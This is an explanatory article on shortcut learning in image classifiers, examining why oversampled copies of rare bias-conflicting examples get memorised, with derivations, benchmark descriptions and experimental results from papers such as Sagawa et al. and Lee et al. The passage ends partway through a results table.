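# Oversampling rare counterexamples to a shortcut: why repeated copies are memorised and what data augmentation adds

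## What is shortcut learning, and what does oversampling the exceptions change?

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning classifier relies on an easy cue that happened to accompany the right label in its training data. The rule it learns, called the shortcut, gives wrong answers when the cue and label don't match. For example, most photographs of camels have desert in the background and most photographs of cows have pasture. A classifier can therefore score well by recognising sand and grass, but then mistake a camel in a pasture for a cow (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2024, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Disagreement Probability*).

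A common remedy is to show the few exceptions, such as the camels in pastures, more often during training. But if the copies are exact, a network can memorise the few repeated images by their incidental details, so many methods also alter each copy at random, which is called augmentation. Most experiments comparing exact copies with augmented ones date from 2019 to 2024 and concern image classifiers.

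Colored MNIST illustrates the problem. To build it, an experimenter assigns a different colour to each digit in MNIST, a standard collection of grey handwritten digits, and paints nearly every image in its digit's colour. A small share of the images, often 0.5%, get one of the other nine colours. *Mitigating Dataset Bias by Using Per-Sample Gradient* (Ahn, Kim and Yun, 2022) gives an example in which a model trained on such a set classifies an orange 0 as a 4, because orange went with 4 in training.

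The shape of the digit is the core feature, which defines the class. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021) call it the intrinsic attribute in *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*. Colour is the bias attribute, which correlates with the label in training but doesn't define the class. An image whose colour points to the correct digit is a bias-aligned example, and one whose colour points to a wrong digit is a bias-conflicting example. Ahn and colleagues, drawing on Nam and colleagues (2020), observe that this kind of correlation does harm mainly when the bias attribute is easier to learn than the core feature. A network learns colour more easily than the difference between a 3 and an 8.

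### Ordinary training and its hidden errors

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters $\theta$ to lower the average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$L_{\text{avg}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i(\theta)$$

Here $\ell_i(\theta)$ is the loss on example $i$, usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label. Every example has the same weight, so a rare kind of example has little total weight.

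A model that uses only colour might assign probability 0.99 to the correct label of each bias-aligned image and 0.001 to the correct label of each bias-conflicting one. The losses on these images are about 0.01 and 6.9 respectively. If 0.5% of the training images are bias-conflicting, the average loss is about 0.045, and the model classifies 99.5% of the images correctly. It could still lower the loss by learning shape, but there is little loss left to reduce.

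Test data with the same correlation as the training data would hide the failure, so researchers use other measures, such as unbiased accuracy, which is accuracy on a test set where the bias attribute does not predict the label. With ten digits and ten colours, a random colour matches its digit one time in ten, so 90% of an unbiased test set is bias-conflicting. A model that used colour alone would score 10% on it.

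In the experiments by Ahn and colleagues, ordinary training scored 60.94% when 0.5% of the training images were bias-conflicting, 79.13% at a share of 1% and 95.12% at 5%. The ordinarily trained model had thus learned a good deal about shape even at the lowest share. Lee and colleagues, in 2021, got only 35.19% at the 0.5% share. They used a plain fully connected network and no augmentation on the digits, while Ahn and colleagues used a convolutional network and applied augmentation to every method, including ordinary training. Scores from different papers on the same benchmark should therefore be compared with care.

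An unbiased test set penalises shortcut use less when there are only two classes, because half of the set is bias-aligned and a model that relies entirely on the shortcut still scores 50%. For a two-class dataset of faces, Lee and colleagues therefore dropped the bias-aligned half and tested only on bias-conflicting images, where such a model scores zero. For ordinary training, Han and colleagues list 77.77% on the unbiased version of that test set and 55.93% on the bias-conflicting version.

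Worst-group accuracy is a model's lowest accuracy on any group in the test set, where each group is one combination of label and bias attribute. In recognising blond hair in photographs of celebrities, models trained in the ordinary way reach 94.9% accuracy on average but 47.7% on the worst group.

### Reweighting and resampling

Two interventions raise the influence of the bias-conflicting examples. Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a weight. Resampling leaves the loss alone and draws some examples more often; when it repeats the same bias-conflicting examples as exact copies, it is plain oversampling. To compare the two, give each example a number $r_i$, with all the $r_i$ adding up to 1. The reweighted loss uses the weights $w_i = n r_i$:

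$$L_{\text{rw}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell_i(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,\ell_i(\theta)$$

The resampled loss is a plain average over a batch of $B$ examples, where each draw $I_b$ picks example $i$ with probability $r_i$:

$$\hat L_{\text{rs}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\ell_{I_b}(\theta)$$

Any single draw has expected loss $\sum_i r_i\,\ell_i(\theta)$, and averaging $B$ such draws leaves the expectation unchanged:

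$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat L_{\text{rs}}(\theta)\big]=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,\ell_i(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,\ell_i(\theta)=L_{\text{rw}}(\theta)$$

The same derivation applies to the gradients, so the two procedures take the same average step from any $\theta$ in plain gradient descent. Han and colleagues rely on this equivalence when they derive a weighted loss and then interpret its weights as sampling probabilities.

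Suppose a training set has 60,000 images, of which 300 (0.5%) are bias-conflicting. These 300 fill half of every batch, as in an experiment by Lee and colleagues that put 128 bias-conflicting images into each batch of 256. One epoch is 60,000 draws.

Half of the 60,000 draws in an epoch fall on the 300 bias-conflicting images, so each is drawn about 100 times. The other half fall on the 59,700 bias-aligned images, so each is drawn about once every two epochs. Over 100 epochs, the training length Ahn and colleagues used for Colored MNIST, each bias-conflicting image is drawn about 10,000 times and each bias-aligned image about 50 times. If bias-conflicting examples make up a share $\rho$ of the training set and fill half of each batch, each is drawn $1/(2\rho)$ times per epoch, which is 50 times at a share of 1% and 10 times at 5%.

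The earlier colour-only model, with losses of 0.01 on typical examples and 6.9 on exceptions, had an average loss of about 0.045. When half the sampled examples are exceptions, its expected loss rises to about 3.5, so colour alone no longer comes close to fitting the training data.

Reweighting gives the same expected loss as resampling if each bias-conflicting image has a weight of 100 and each bias-aligned one about 0.5, but its updates are noisier. A uniformly drawn batch of 256 contains 1.28 bias-conflicting images on average, and about 28% of batches contain none. The model therefore takes some steps with no counterexamples and others in which one or two images usually carry a weight of 100 each. Resampling spreads the same total influence more evenly across batches.

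Giving each group half the draws is a convention, whereas Han and colleagues derive their weights from an explicit goal. They minimise the larger of two average losses, one over the bias-aligned group and one over the bias-conflicting group. They assume that the bias-conflicting group has the larger loss, and they make this true at the start of training by initialising the final model from one that relies on the shortcut. The goal then reduces to minimising the average loss on the bias-conflicting group alone. In the 300-image example, if the groups were known perfectly, each bias-conflicting image would be drawn with probability 1/300 and every other image with probability zero. In practice the groups aren't known perfectly, and the estimated weights still give bias-aligned images some of the draws.

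None of this brings a new image into the training set. The distinct-example count, meaning the number of different bias-conflicting examples, stays at 300 however often each one comes up. A bound from the same paper shows why that number matters. Let $L_a$ and $L_c$ be the expected losses on new bias-aligned and bias-conflicting examples. If the loss never exceeds a constant $C$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

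$$|L_a-L_c|\le 2\max_b \hat L_b + C\max_b\sqrt{\frac{8\log(2/\delta)}{n_b}}$$

where $b$ ranges over the two groups, $\hat L_b$ is the training loss of group $b$, and $n_b$ is the number of training examples in it. Oversampling can push the first term down. For 300 examples and $\delta=0.05$ the second term is about $0.31\,C$. If 30,000 draws counted as 30,000 examples, it would fall to about $0.03\,C$.

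Han and colleagues write that their resampling reduces both terms, but their proof does not establish the reduction in the second. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which requires independent examples, and a copy is not independent of its original. The inequality also assumes a model fixed in advance, whereas a network is trained on the same images, so the true gap may be wider. In addition to copying examples, their method applies random crops, colour changes and rotations for most of their image datasets.

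### Finding the exceptions without labels for the bias

Oversampling requires knowing which examples to oversample, and most datasets carry no label for the bias attribute. The usual answer is to train a first model, the biased model, so that it relies on the shortcut, and to treat its errors as a sign of bias-conflicting examples. Its training uses the generalised cross-entropy (GCE),

$$\ell_{\text{GCE}}=\frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q}, \qquad 0<q\le 1,$$

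where $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. As $q$ approaches zero, the formula turns into ordinary cross-entropy. The gradient of GCE is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p^{\,q}$, so at the usual setting $q=0.7$ an example with $p=0.9$ keeps 93% of its gradient and one with $p=0.1$ keeps 20%. Examples that the model already finds easy dominate, and early in training those are the bias-aligned ones. From the finished biased model, Han and colleagues compute how far it disagrees with each label, $1-p_i$, and draw example $i$ with probability $(1-p_i)/\sum_j(1-p_j)$. Ahn and colleagues draw each example in proportion to the norm of its cross-entropy gradient, and to save computation they take only the gradient of the last layer. That gradient is the model's prediction error multiplied by the features entering the layer, so the two scores usually rise together.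 The theoretical optimum that Ahn and colleagues derive for their rule covers a one-dimensional toy problem; for real networks they rely on experiments.

How well this works depends on how thoroughly the biased model adopts the shortcut. On Colored MNIST with a 0.5% bias-conflicting share, Han and colleagues' biased model scored 18.55% on the unbiased test set at $q=0.7$, whereas using colour alone would give 10%. The biased model's confidence also matters. Suppose that in the 60,000-image set it assigned probability 0.99 to the label of every bias-aligned image and 0.01 to that of every bias-conflicting one. Disagreements of 0.01 on 59,700 bias-aligned images would total 597, and disagreements of 0.99 on 300 bias-conflicting images would total 297, so only about a third of the draws would fall on bias-conflicting images. Han and colleagues therefore adjust the model's confidence with a temperature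 chosen for each dataset.

Bias-conflicting examples also interfere with training the biased model, because it learns something about the core feature from them. In *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2022) therefore filter them out first. They train five models briefly, discard every image whose label gets a probability below 0.99 from a majority of the five, and train the biased model on the rest.

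Their counts also show how well the filter detects bias-conflicting images in datasets where these nominally make up 1%. On Colored MNIST, the filter caught nearly all of the 491 bias-conflicting images and mistakenly discarded about 20 of the 54,509 bias-aligned ones. On a dataset of faces, it caught about 145 of 192 but also discarded nearly 1,500 bias-aligned images. Oversampling the discarded faces would therefore mostly repeat bias-aligned ones, though Lee and colleagues do not use them that way. These results suggest that a filter's success in finding odd-coloured digits is weak evidence that it will work on photographs.

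### The benchmarks

Eight datasets recur in this literature. Colored MNIST, described above, has 55,000 training images in the versions these papers use. The 2021 version by Lee and colleagues contains 249 bias-conflicting images at a nominal share of 0.5%.

Ahn and colleagues built Multi-bias MNIST because they considered Colored MNIST too simple. It surrounds the digit with a letter, an item of clothing and a Japanese character, and colours all four. The digit's shape is the core feature. The other three shapes and the four colours are bias attributes, each of which independently matches the digit with probability $1-\rho$. The rare group is therefore hard to define. At $\rho=10\%$, 48% of the images match on all seven bias attributes, while an image has a one in ten million chance of conflicting on all seven. At $\rho=30\%$, the expected number of images that conflict on all seven is about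 12 in 55,000.

Corrupted CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs of ten kinds of object, such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Each class has its own corruption, such as frost or added noise, which is applied to most of its images. The choice of corruptions affects the difficulty. When exceptions made up 0.5% of the training images, the method of Nam and colleagues scored 28.57% with one set of ten corruptions, and 33.95% and 35.07% with two others.

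Biased FFHQ is a dataset of face photographs in which the label is age and the bias attribute is gender. Most of the women are young (10 to 29) and most of the men are old (40 to 59). Ahn and colleagues describe gender as the target and age as the bias attribute, but either way the bias-conflicting images are the older women and younger men. At the standard 0.5% share, 96 of the 19,200 images are bias-conflicting.

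The biased action recognition (BAR) dataset has six actions, each tied to a typical place. For example, the training images of climbing show rock walls, while the test images show other settings such as ice cliffs. The original training set contains no bias-conflicting images, so plain oversampling has none to repeat, and any gain from resampling must come from how it chooses among bias-aligned images. Lee and colleagues rebuilt the dataset in 2022 with 14 or 85 bias-conflicting images.

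| Training set | Total images | 0.5% share | 1% share | 2% share | 5% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 55,000 | 249 | 491 | 986 | 2,449 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | about 45,000 | 228 | 442 | 887 | 2,242 |
| Biased FFHQ | 19,200 | 96 | 192 | 384 | 960 |
| BAR (rebuilt) | about 1,800 | – | 14 | – | 85 |

*Bias-conflicting training images at each nominal share, from the two papers by Lee and colleagues.*

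Researchers usually report worst-group accuracy on the remaining three datasets. CelebA is a large collection of celebrity photographs. The task is to tell blond hair from other hair, the bias attribute is gender, and only 6% of the blond images show men. Waterbirds consists of cut-out photographs of birds placed on backgrounds of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the small groups are waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.

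CivilComments is a set of online comments that a model must classify as toxic or non-toxic, with mentions of demographic groups as the bias attribute. The correlation is much weaker than in the coloured digits: 31.4% of the comments that mention Black people are labelled toxic, compared with 9.1% of those that mention Christians. CivilComments is also the only text dataset of the eight, and colour jitter and rotation have no direct equivalent for sentences.

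## Why does a model memorise repeated examples instead of learning the core feature?

A network can lower its loss on a repeated exception by learning the core feature, which also helps on new exceptions. It can also memorise details peculiar to that image, such as a wobble in a pen stroke. Either can bring the training loss to zero, so the loss alone doesn't determine which the network learns. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020), Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues argue that large models tend towards the solution that requires memorising fewer examples. They proved a version of this for a linear model and tested its consequences on photographs.

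### The cost of memorising in a linear model

In their linear model each example has a label $y$ and a bias attribute $a$, both either $+1$ or $-1$. The two agree on the $n_a$ bias-aligned examples and differ on the $n_c$ bias-conflicting ones, which makes $n=n_a+n_c$ in total. The model sees one core feature, one bias feature (Sagawa and colleagues call it spurious) and $N$ noise features:

$$x_{\text{core}}\sim\mathcal N(y,\sigma_{\text{core}}^2),\qquad x_{\text{bias}}\sim\mathcal N(a,\sigma_{\text{bias}}^2),\qquad x_{\text{noise}}\sim\mathcal N\!\left(0,\tfrac{\sigma^2}{N}I_N\right)$$

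The model multiplies the features by a weight vector $w$ and predicts the sign of the score $w\cdot x$. The noise features carry no information about the label, but they let the model memorise individual examples. When $N$ is large, the noise vectors of different examples are almost at right angles, and each has a squared length of about $\sigma^2$. Adding $\alpha$ times one example's noise vector to $w$ therefore shifts that example's score by about $\alpha\sigma^2$ and barely affects any other score. It also adds about $\alpha^2\sigma^2$ to the squared length of $w$.

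When there are far more noise features than examples, many weight vectors classify the whole training set correctly. As explained below, long training leads to the direction of the shortest $w$ that gives every example a margin, $y\,(w\cdot x)$, of at least 1. The model therefore ends up using whichever features meet this condition with the shortest $w$.

A simplified case gives a sense of the sizes. Suppose that the bias feature has no noise, that $\sigma_{\text{core}}=1$, and that the noise vectors are exactly at right angles. A model that uses the shortcut can put weight 1 on the bias feature, which gives every bias-aligned example a margin of 1. Each bias-conflicting example gets $-1$ from that feature, so its noise vector has to supply the missing 2. This takes $\alpha=2/\sigma^2$ in size and adds $4/\sigma^2$ to the squared length:

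$$\|w_{\text{shortcut}}\|^2 = 1+\frac{4\,n_c}{\sigma^2}$$

A model that uses the core feature has a different problem. The core feature is noisy, and for about 16% of all examples it points to the wrong label. If $v$ is the weight on the core feature and $z=y\,x_{\text{core}}$, an example gets a margin of $vz$ from that feature, and its noise vector must supply the rest whenever $vz$ is below 1. With the best choice of $v$, about 0.68, the average cost comes to $0.46/\sigma^2$ per example:

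$$\|w_{\text{core}}\|^2 \approx 0.46+\frac{0.46\,n}{\sigma^2}$$

For 60,000 images with 300 exceptions and $\sigma^2=1$, the shortcut solution has a squared length of 1,201 and the core solution about 27,700. The shortcut solution is much shorter because it requires memorising only the exceptions, while the core solution requires memorising a fixed fraction of the whole training set. Sagawa and colleagues prove the same pattern more generally, with an upper bound for the shortcut solution that grows in proportion to $n_c$ and a lower bound for every solution without the bias feature that grows in proportion to $n$.

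Real solutions can mix the two features, and the main theorem covers mixtures too. With enough noise features, worst-group accuracy is at most one third, whether or not the training loss upweights the rare groups. With no noise features, a model trained with that upweighting has worst-group accuracy above three quarters. The proof for the large model requires that at most one example in 2,001 be bias-conflicting, about a tenth of the 0.5% share common in the benchmarks.

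In simulations of less extreme cases, Sagawa and colleagues generated 3,000 examples, 10% of them bias-conflicting, and trained models of increasing size with weights that gave every group equal influence. The best worst-group accuracy, 71.5%, came from a model too small to fit all the training data. The largest models fitted all of it, and their worst-group accuracy levelled off at about 45%. Large models did best when the researchers removed the signal from the bias features or made the groups equal in size, so model size alone didn't cause the low worst-group accuracy.

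Copying an exception doesn't change any of these costs. A copy has the same noise vector as its original, so the weight that memorises the original already fits the copy. Even if the 300 exceptions come up 30,000 times per epoch, the shortcut solution still costs 1,201. If the training set instead had 30,000 different exceptions alongside its 59,700 bias-aligned images, each exception would need its own memorising weight. The shortcut would then cost about 80,000, even with its weight on the bias feature readjusted for the new mix, while the core feature would cost about 41,500.

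### Copies and the hard-margin separator

The same point holds for any linear model on separable data, meaning data that some linear rule classifies without error. Of these rules, the hard-margin separator is the one whose boundary is farthest from the nearest training point. It has the same direction as the shortest $w$ with all margins at least 1. Three examples are enough to show how copies affect the separator.

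| Example | Label | Core feature | Bias feature | Private detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-aligned | +1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Bias-aligned | −1 | −0.2 | −1 | 0 |
| Bias-conflicting | +1 | 0.2 | −1 | 1 |

*A small separable data set. The core feature always has the right sign but is weak.*

The two bias-aligned examples are mirror images and impose the same condition on the weights, so there are only two conditions:

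$$0.2\,w_1+w_2\ge 1,\qquad 0.2\,w_1-w_2+w_3\ge 1$$

The shortest solution is $w=(5/6,\;5/6,\;5/3)$, with a squared length of about 4.2. Using the core feature alone would require $w_1=5$, which gives a squared length of 25. The shortest solution puts its largest weight on the private detail of the one exception. A new exception without that detail, $(0.2,-1,0)$, gets a score of $1/6-5/6=-2/3$, so the model mislabels it.

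Adding 99 copies of the exception only repeats the condition $0.2\,w_1-w_2+w_3\ge 1$, which was already there. The set of allowed weights and its shortest member stay the same, so the new exception still scores $-2/3$.

Adding different exceptions does change the result. If each one has the same core and bias features but its own private detail, in a separate coordinate, then each adds a new condition and another memorising weight that increases the solution's length. With seven different exceptions, the shortest solution has $w_1\approx 2.69$ and $w_2\approx 0.46$. In this example, a new exception then scores about $+0.07$, which is correct, whereas training on a hundred copies of one exception would still misclassify it.

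Soudry and colleagues (2018) studied gradient descent on linear models trained with cross-entropy on separable data. As Byrd and Lipton (2018) summarise the result in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, no finite $w$ minimises the loss, because scaling up any separating $w$ lowers it further. The length of $w$ grows without limit, while its direction converges to that of the hard-margin separator. Oversampling and reweighting don't affect this limit, because the separator depends only on where the training points lie. Sagawa and colleagues use a related result from Rosset and colleagues (2004), who reached the same separator by shrinking an L2 penalty (a penalty on the squared length of the weights) towards zero.

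A short calculation shows how the weights lose their influence. Write $w=Ru$, where $R$ is the length of $w$ and $u$ its direction, and let $\mu_i$ be the margin of example $i$ under $u$. Once margins are large, the cross-entropy loss is close to $e^{-R\mu_i}$. With weights $r_i$ the total is

$$\sum_i r_i\,e^{-R\mu_i}=\sum_i \exp\!\left[-R\left(\mu_i-\frac{\log r_i}{R}\right)\right]$$

Drawing an example 100 times as often therefore has the same effect as lowering its margin $\mu_i$ by $4.6/R$. This matters when $R$ is small and disappears as $R$ grows, though it can do so slowly. In a linear model the gradient shrinks along with the loss, so margins grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps. If training stops early, the copies may still have a clear effect on the model.

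The calculation also depends on the shape of the loss. If the loss on a well-classified example fell as a power of its margin, $(R\mu_i)^{-k}$ for some $k>0$, the total would be $R^{-k}\sum_i r_i\,\mu_i^{-k}$. The length $R$ would factor out, and the best direction would depend on the weights $r_i$ no matter how long training continued. Such a loss would keep the margins on the repeated exceptions large, but the model could still get those margins from private details.

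### Weights that fade in deep networks

Deep networks are not linear, so the limit that Soudry and colleagues found may not apply to them. Byrd and Lipton tested whether the effect of loss weights also fades in deep networks. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each, and multiplied the loss on one class by factors from 1:256 to 256:1. Early in training, the loss weights strongly affected the share of test images that the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, there was no clear relation between the loss weights and that share.

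The 17 differently weighted versions agreed on the label of an average test image 82% of the time, while networks with the same weighting but different random starting points agreed 78% of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates the agreement between weightings, because Byrd and Lipton first took a majority vote over nine random starts for each weighting, which removes some of the randomness. Even so, changing the weights by a factor of tens of thousands seems to have had little effect by the end of training.

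Byrd and Lipton saw the effect fade in the same way with a residual network (a deeper design with connections that skip layers), with another pair of image classes, with the Adam optimiser, and with the language model BERT on a task of recognising paraphrases. An L2 penalty restored part of the effect, as did batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. They had predicted this difference between the L2 penalty and dropout. The penalty stops the weights from growing indefinitely, so the network never gets close to the limit in which only the hard-margin separator matters, whereas dropout doesn't penalise large weights.

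Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later formally explained why the effect of the weights fades, using margin theory and the solutions that gradient descent favours. A project report, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), repeated the test on the same small photographs. It again found that weights mattered mainly early in training, and that an L2 penalty preserved their effect while dropout did not.

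These experiments weighted whole classes, cats and dogs, and did not plant a shortcut in either. They show that class weights can stop having an effect once a network fits its training data, but not what the network then uses to classify the rare examples.

### Model size, upweighting and subsampling on photographs

Sagawa and colleagues tested models on two datasets that contain a shortcut, the CelebA hair-colour task and Waterbirds. On CelebA they trained residual networks with widths from 1 to 96. On Waterbirds they passed features from a pretrained network through between 1 and 10,000 random projections, then fitted a linear classifier. In both cases they upweighted the rare groups so that every group contributed equally to the loss. They did not augment the photographs, so the network received each rare image in the same form every time.

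| Training | Model | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | any size | below 50% | about 56% |
| Rare groups upweighted | best small model | 74.4% | 73.4% |
| Rare groups upweighted | large, fits all training data | falls below 40% | at most 57.6% |

*Worst-group test accuracy in the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, converted from the error rates they report.*

Upweighting worked only for models too small to fit every training example. The best small CelebA model got 87.6% of its worst training group right, and the best small Waterbirds model 82.3%. These models couldn't memorise all the exceptions, so the upweighted exceptions forced them to rely on something more general. The large models classified every training image correctly but did about as badly on the worst group as models trained without weights. Average accuracy, however, rose with model size.

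The large CelebA networks offer fairly direct evidence of memorisation. They classified every blond man in the training set correctly but got more than 60% of those in the test set wrong. They had trained for only 50 epochs, with batch normalisation and a weak L2 penalty. Byrd and Lipton found that both can preserve some of the effect of importance weights, but they weren't enough here. A much stronger L2 penalty improved worst-group accuracy but somewhat lowered average accuracy.

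The cost argument suggests removing bias-aligned examples instead. Subsampling discards images at random from the larger groups until every group is as small as the smallest. This produces the same even mix of groups as oversampling, but it changes the cost of memorising. In the simplified linear case with 300 images of each kind, the bias feature no longer helps, and memorising all 600 images has a cost of 600, compared with about 280 for the core solution.

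On CelebA, subsampling kept 3.4% of the training images. A large network trained on them reached 84.9% on the worst group and 88.9% on average, compared with 74.4% and 88.7% for the best small model trained on all the images with upweighting. Worst-group accuracy now also improved with model size on Waterbirds, where subsampling kept 4.6% of the images, and on the simulated data. These results are hard to explain if the main problem is how often the exceptions come up, because subsampling only removes other images. Average accuracy on CelebA was lower with subsampling than the 95.4% reached by the largest network trained on all the images without weights.

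One baseline in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) trains on a random 10% of the data, chosen using group labels, apparently to balance the groups. Another trains on all the data and apparently balances the groups during training. The smaller set gave better worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (92.67% against 89.98%) and on UrbanCars-B, a set of car images with misleading surroundings (84.00% against 74.53%). It gave worse worst-group accuracy on MetaShift, an image collection with misleading contexts (70.14% against 75.69%), and on the paper's version of Colored MNIST (71.68% against 81.46%).

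Subsampling therefore doesn't always have an advantage. The Colored MNIST result is a weak test of balancing, though. Only 0.5% of the full dataset was bias-conflicting, so a 10% subset with no repeated images could be at most 5% bias-conflicting. Accuracy also varied widely between runs, with a reported spread of 13.83 points.

### Why copies do not reduce sampling error

In the linear analysis, 300 images copied 100 times count as 300 images. Han and colleagues claim that upsampling reduces the sampling-error term in their bound, but the copies should count as only 300 images there too.

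The claim fails even for a model that never saw the images during training. Let $s^2$ be the variance of this model's loss over new bias-conflicting images. Collect $n_c$ such images independently, then draw from them $M$ times with replacement and average the loss. The average varies for two reasons, which are the luck of which images ended up in the collection and the luck of the draws:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{average})=\frac{s^2}{n_c}+\frac{s^2}{M}\left(1-\frac{1}{n_c}\right)$$

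More draws shrink only the term containing $M$. With 300 images and 30,000 draws, the standard deviation is $0.058\,s$, compared with $0.0058\,s$ for 30,000 independent images. However many times the 300 images are drawn, the standard deviation can't fall below $s/\sqrt{300}$. Repeated drawing gives a more precise estimate of the average loss on those images, but no further information about other exceptions.

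The bound also assumes that the model is fixed in advance, and this assumption matters more for memorisation. It allows the proof to use Hoeffding's inequality to show that each group's training loss is within $C\sqrt{2\log(|\mathcal B|/\delta)/n_b}$ of its expected loss, where $|\mathcal B|$ is the number of groups.

The CelebA experiment shows how badly this can fail for a trained network. The balanced subset held 3.4% of the images in four equal groups, so the smallest group, blond men, made up about 0.85% of the more than 160,000 training images, or roughly 1,400. With error rate as the loss, four groups and $\delta=0.05$, the inequality allows a difference of about 8 percentage points between training and test error. The large networks had no training errors on this group and test errors above 60%. The inequality is sound, but it assumes a fresh sample, and these networks had already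 adapted to the images.

The remaining part of the bound, twice the larger of the two training losses, adds to the problem because a network can bring it close to zero either by memorising every exception or by learning the core feature. A small value is therefore little evidence that the model will handle new exceptions, unless the model lacks the capacity to memorise. The bound may still help explain why group size matters, but it doesn't support the claim that copies can replace new examples.

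### Signs of memorisation during training

Several later papers study how memorisation develops during training. In *Echoes*, Hu, Tu and Sang (2023) trained networks for 30 epochs on CelebA and on UrbanCars, and measured the error on each group of training images after every epoch. On CelebA the task was to recognise smiling faces, with gender and age as bias attributes. They tried both ordinary cross-entropy and generalised cross-entropy, which is meant to keep a biased model relying on the shortcut.

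Training error fell in every group, including those that conflicted with one or both bias attributes. On CelebA, the ordinary network's training error on bias-conflicting images was close to zero by the end. These images were not oversampled, so the network had seen each one only about 30 times. In the earlier example, where copies of 300 exceptions fill half of every batch, the network sees each exception that often within the first third of an epoch.

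Hu and colleagues interpret the curves as overfitting. That is plausible, but training error would also fall if the network had learned to recognise smiles. The curves are evidence of memorisation only when combined with test results for the same groups. The curves do show a practical problem for methods that use a biased model's errors to find exceptions, because those errors disappear as training continues. Stopping after an epoch or two does not easily solve this, because the biased model still misclassifies many bias-aligned images at that point.

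Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, isolate the role of incidental details more cleanly. In their simulated data, the bias attribute matches the label in 90% of training examples, and its feature is scaled so that a model learns it quickly. The core feature always matches the label but is smaller, so the model learns it slowly. The researchers train the same kind of model on this data with and without noise unique to each example.

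Without the noise, the model first learns the shortcut and gets the bias-aligned examples right. It can then fit the exceptions only through the core feature, so it shifts to that feature and does well on new exceptions. With the noise, it fits the exceptions using details unique to each one and reaches zero training loss. Training then no longer pushes it to learn the core feature, so it fails on new exceptions. Bayat and colleagues also prove a matching result for a linear model as the training set grows very large.

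The three-example data set above behaves the same way. Without the private-detail column, the two conditions become $0.2\,w_1+w_2\ge1$ and $0.2\,w_1-w_2\ge1$, and the shortest solution is $w=(5,0)$, which uses only the core feature.

This result addresses a case that Sagawa and colleagues acknowledged but didn't model, where the core feature is reliable but hard to learn. Their model uses the shortcut because the core feature is noisier. The digit shapes in Colored MNIST seem closer to the case they left out, since shape identifies a digit well but takes longer to learn than colour. Memorisation can evidently block the core feature in either case. However, Bayat and colleagues used ordinary training in this simulation, so it doesn't measure the effect of copying the exceptions.

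They also built a training method around the difference between fitted and held-out examples. Two auxiliary networks each train on half the data and predict the other half, so neither can have memorised the examples it predicts. The method uses these predictions to adjust the main network's loss so that examples the auxiliary networks get wrong count for more. When group labels were used only to choose among trained models, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.2% under ordinary training to 90.5% on CelebA, and from 72.6% to 88.1% on Waterbirds. The gains suggest that held-out errors are a useful signal, but the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of limiting memorisation from that of giving rare examples more influence.

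Fazla and Hashemi trained a network on Waterbirds and, every few epochs, showed it training images of landbirds on land in three forms: the full picture, the bird alone and the background alone. The network's outputs for the background settled much sooner than those for the bird. This shows that the network learns the shortcut first, but not how it later fits the exceptions, because the images come from the largest bias-aligned group.

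They back this up with a theorem about very wide networks early in training. Let $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$ be the strengths of the bias and core features, and $\alpha$ the share of bias-aligned examples. The shortcut dominates at first if

$$\beta_s\,(2\alpha-1)>\beta_c$$

While the condition holds, bias-conflicting examples have negative expected margins, so the network tends to misclassify them. At $\alpha=0.95$, the factor $2\alpha-1$ is 0.9. If half of all draws are bias-conflicting, the effective $\alpha$ in the average gradient is 0.5 and the factor is zero, so the condition cannot hold.

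Plain oversampling should therefore weaken the shortcut at the start of training, which agrees with the effect of importance weighting that Byrd and Lipton observed in that period. The theorem covers only this early period. As a large network fits the copied images, sampling them more often has less and less influence on its decision rule, and the network can still end up relying on the shortcut and memorising a few hundred exceptions.

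## Does the number of different examples matter more than how often they are shown?

The linear analysis implies that a few different exceptions counter a shortcut better than many copies of one. In 2021, Lee and colleagues trained networks while separately varying the number of different bias-conflicting images and the share of each batch that those images filled. Accuracy rose with both, but the number of different images had the larger effect.

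### Two pools and two sampling rates

The experiment used Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10. For each dataset, the researchers drew bias-conflicting images from either the version where they make up a nominal 5% of images or the version where they make up 1%. The 5% pool has about five times as many different images. Each batch of 256 contained either 128 bias-conflicting images (50%) or 2 (which the paper rounds to 1%). The researchers ran each combination three times and measured unbiased accuracy.

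| Dataset | Pool (different images) | Sampling rate | Draws per image per epoch | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 5% (2,449) | 50% | 11 | 83.77 ± 2.03 |
| Colored MNIST | 1% (491) | 50% | 56 | 67.19 ± 1.99 |
| Colored MNIST | 5% (2,449) | 1% | 0.18 | 77.97 ± 6.00 |
| Colored MNIST | 1% (491) | 1% | 0.88 | 49.91 ± 4.22 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 5% (2,242) | 50% | 10 | 46.99 ± 0.82 |
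| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 1% (442) | 50% | 51 | 33.08 ± 0.80 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 5% (2,242) | 1% | 0.16 | 36.66 ± 0.55 |
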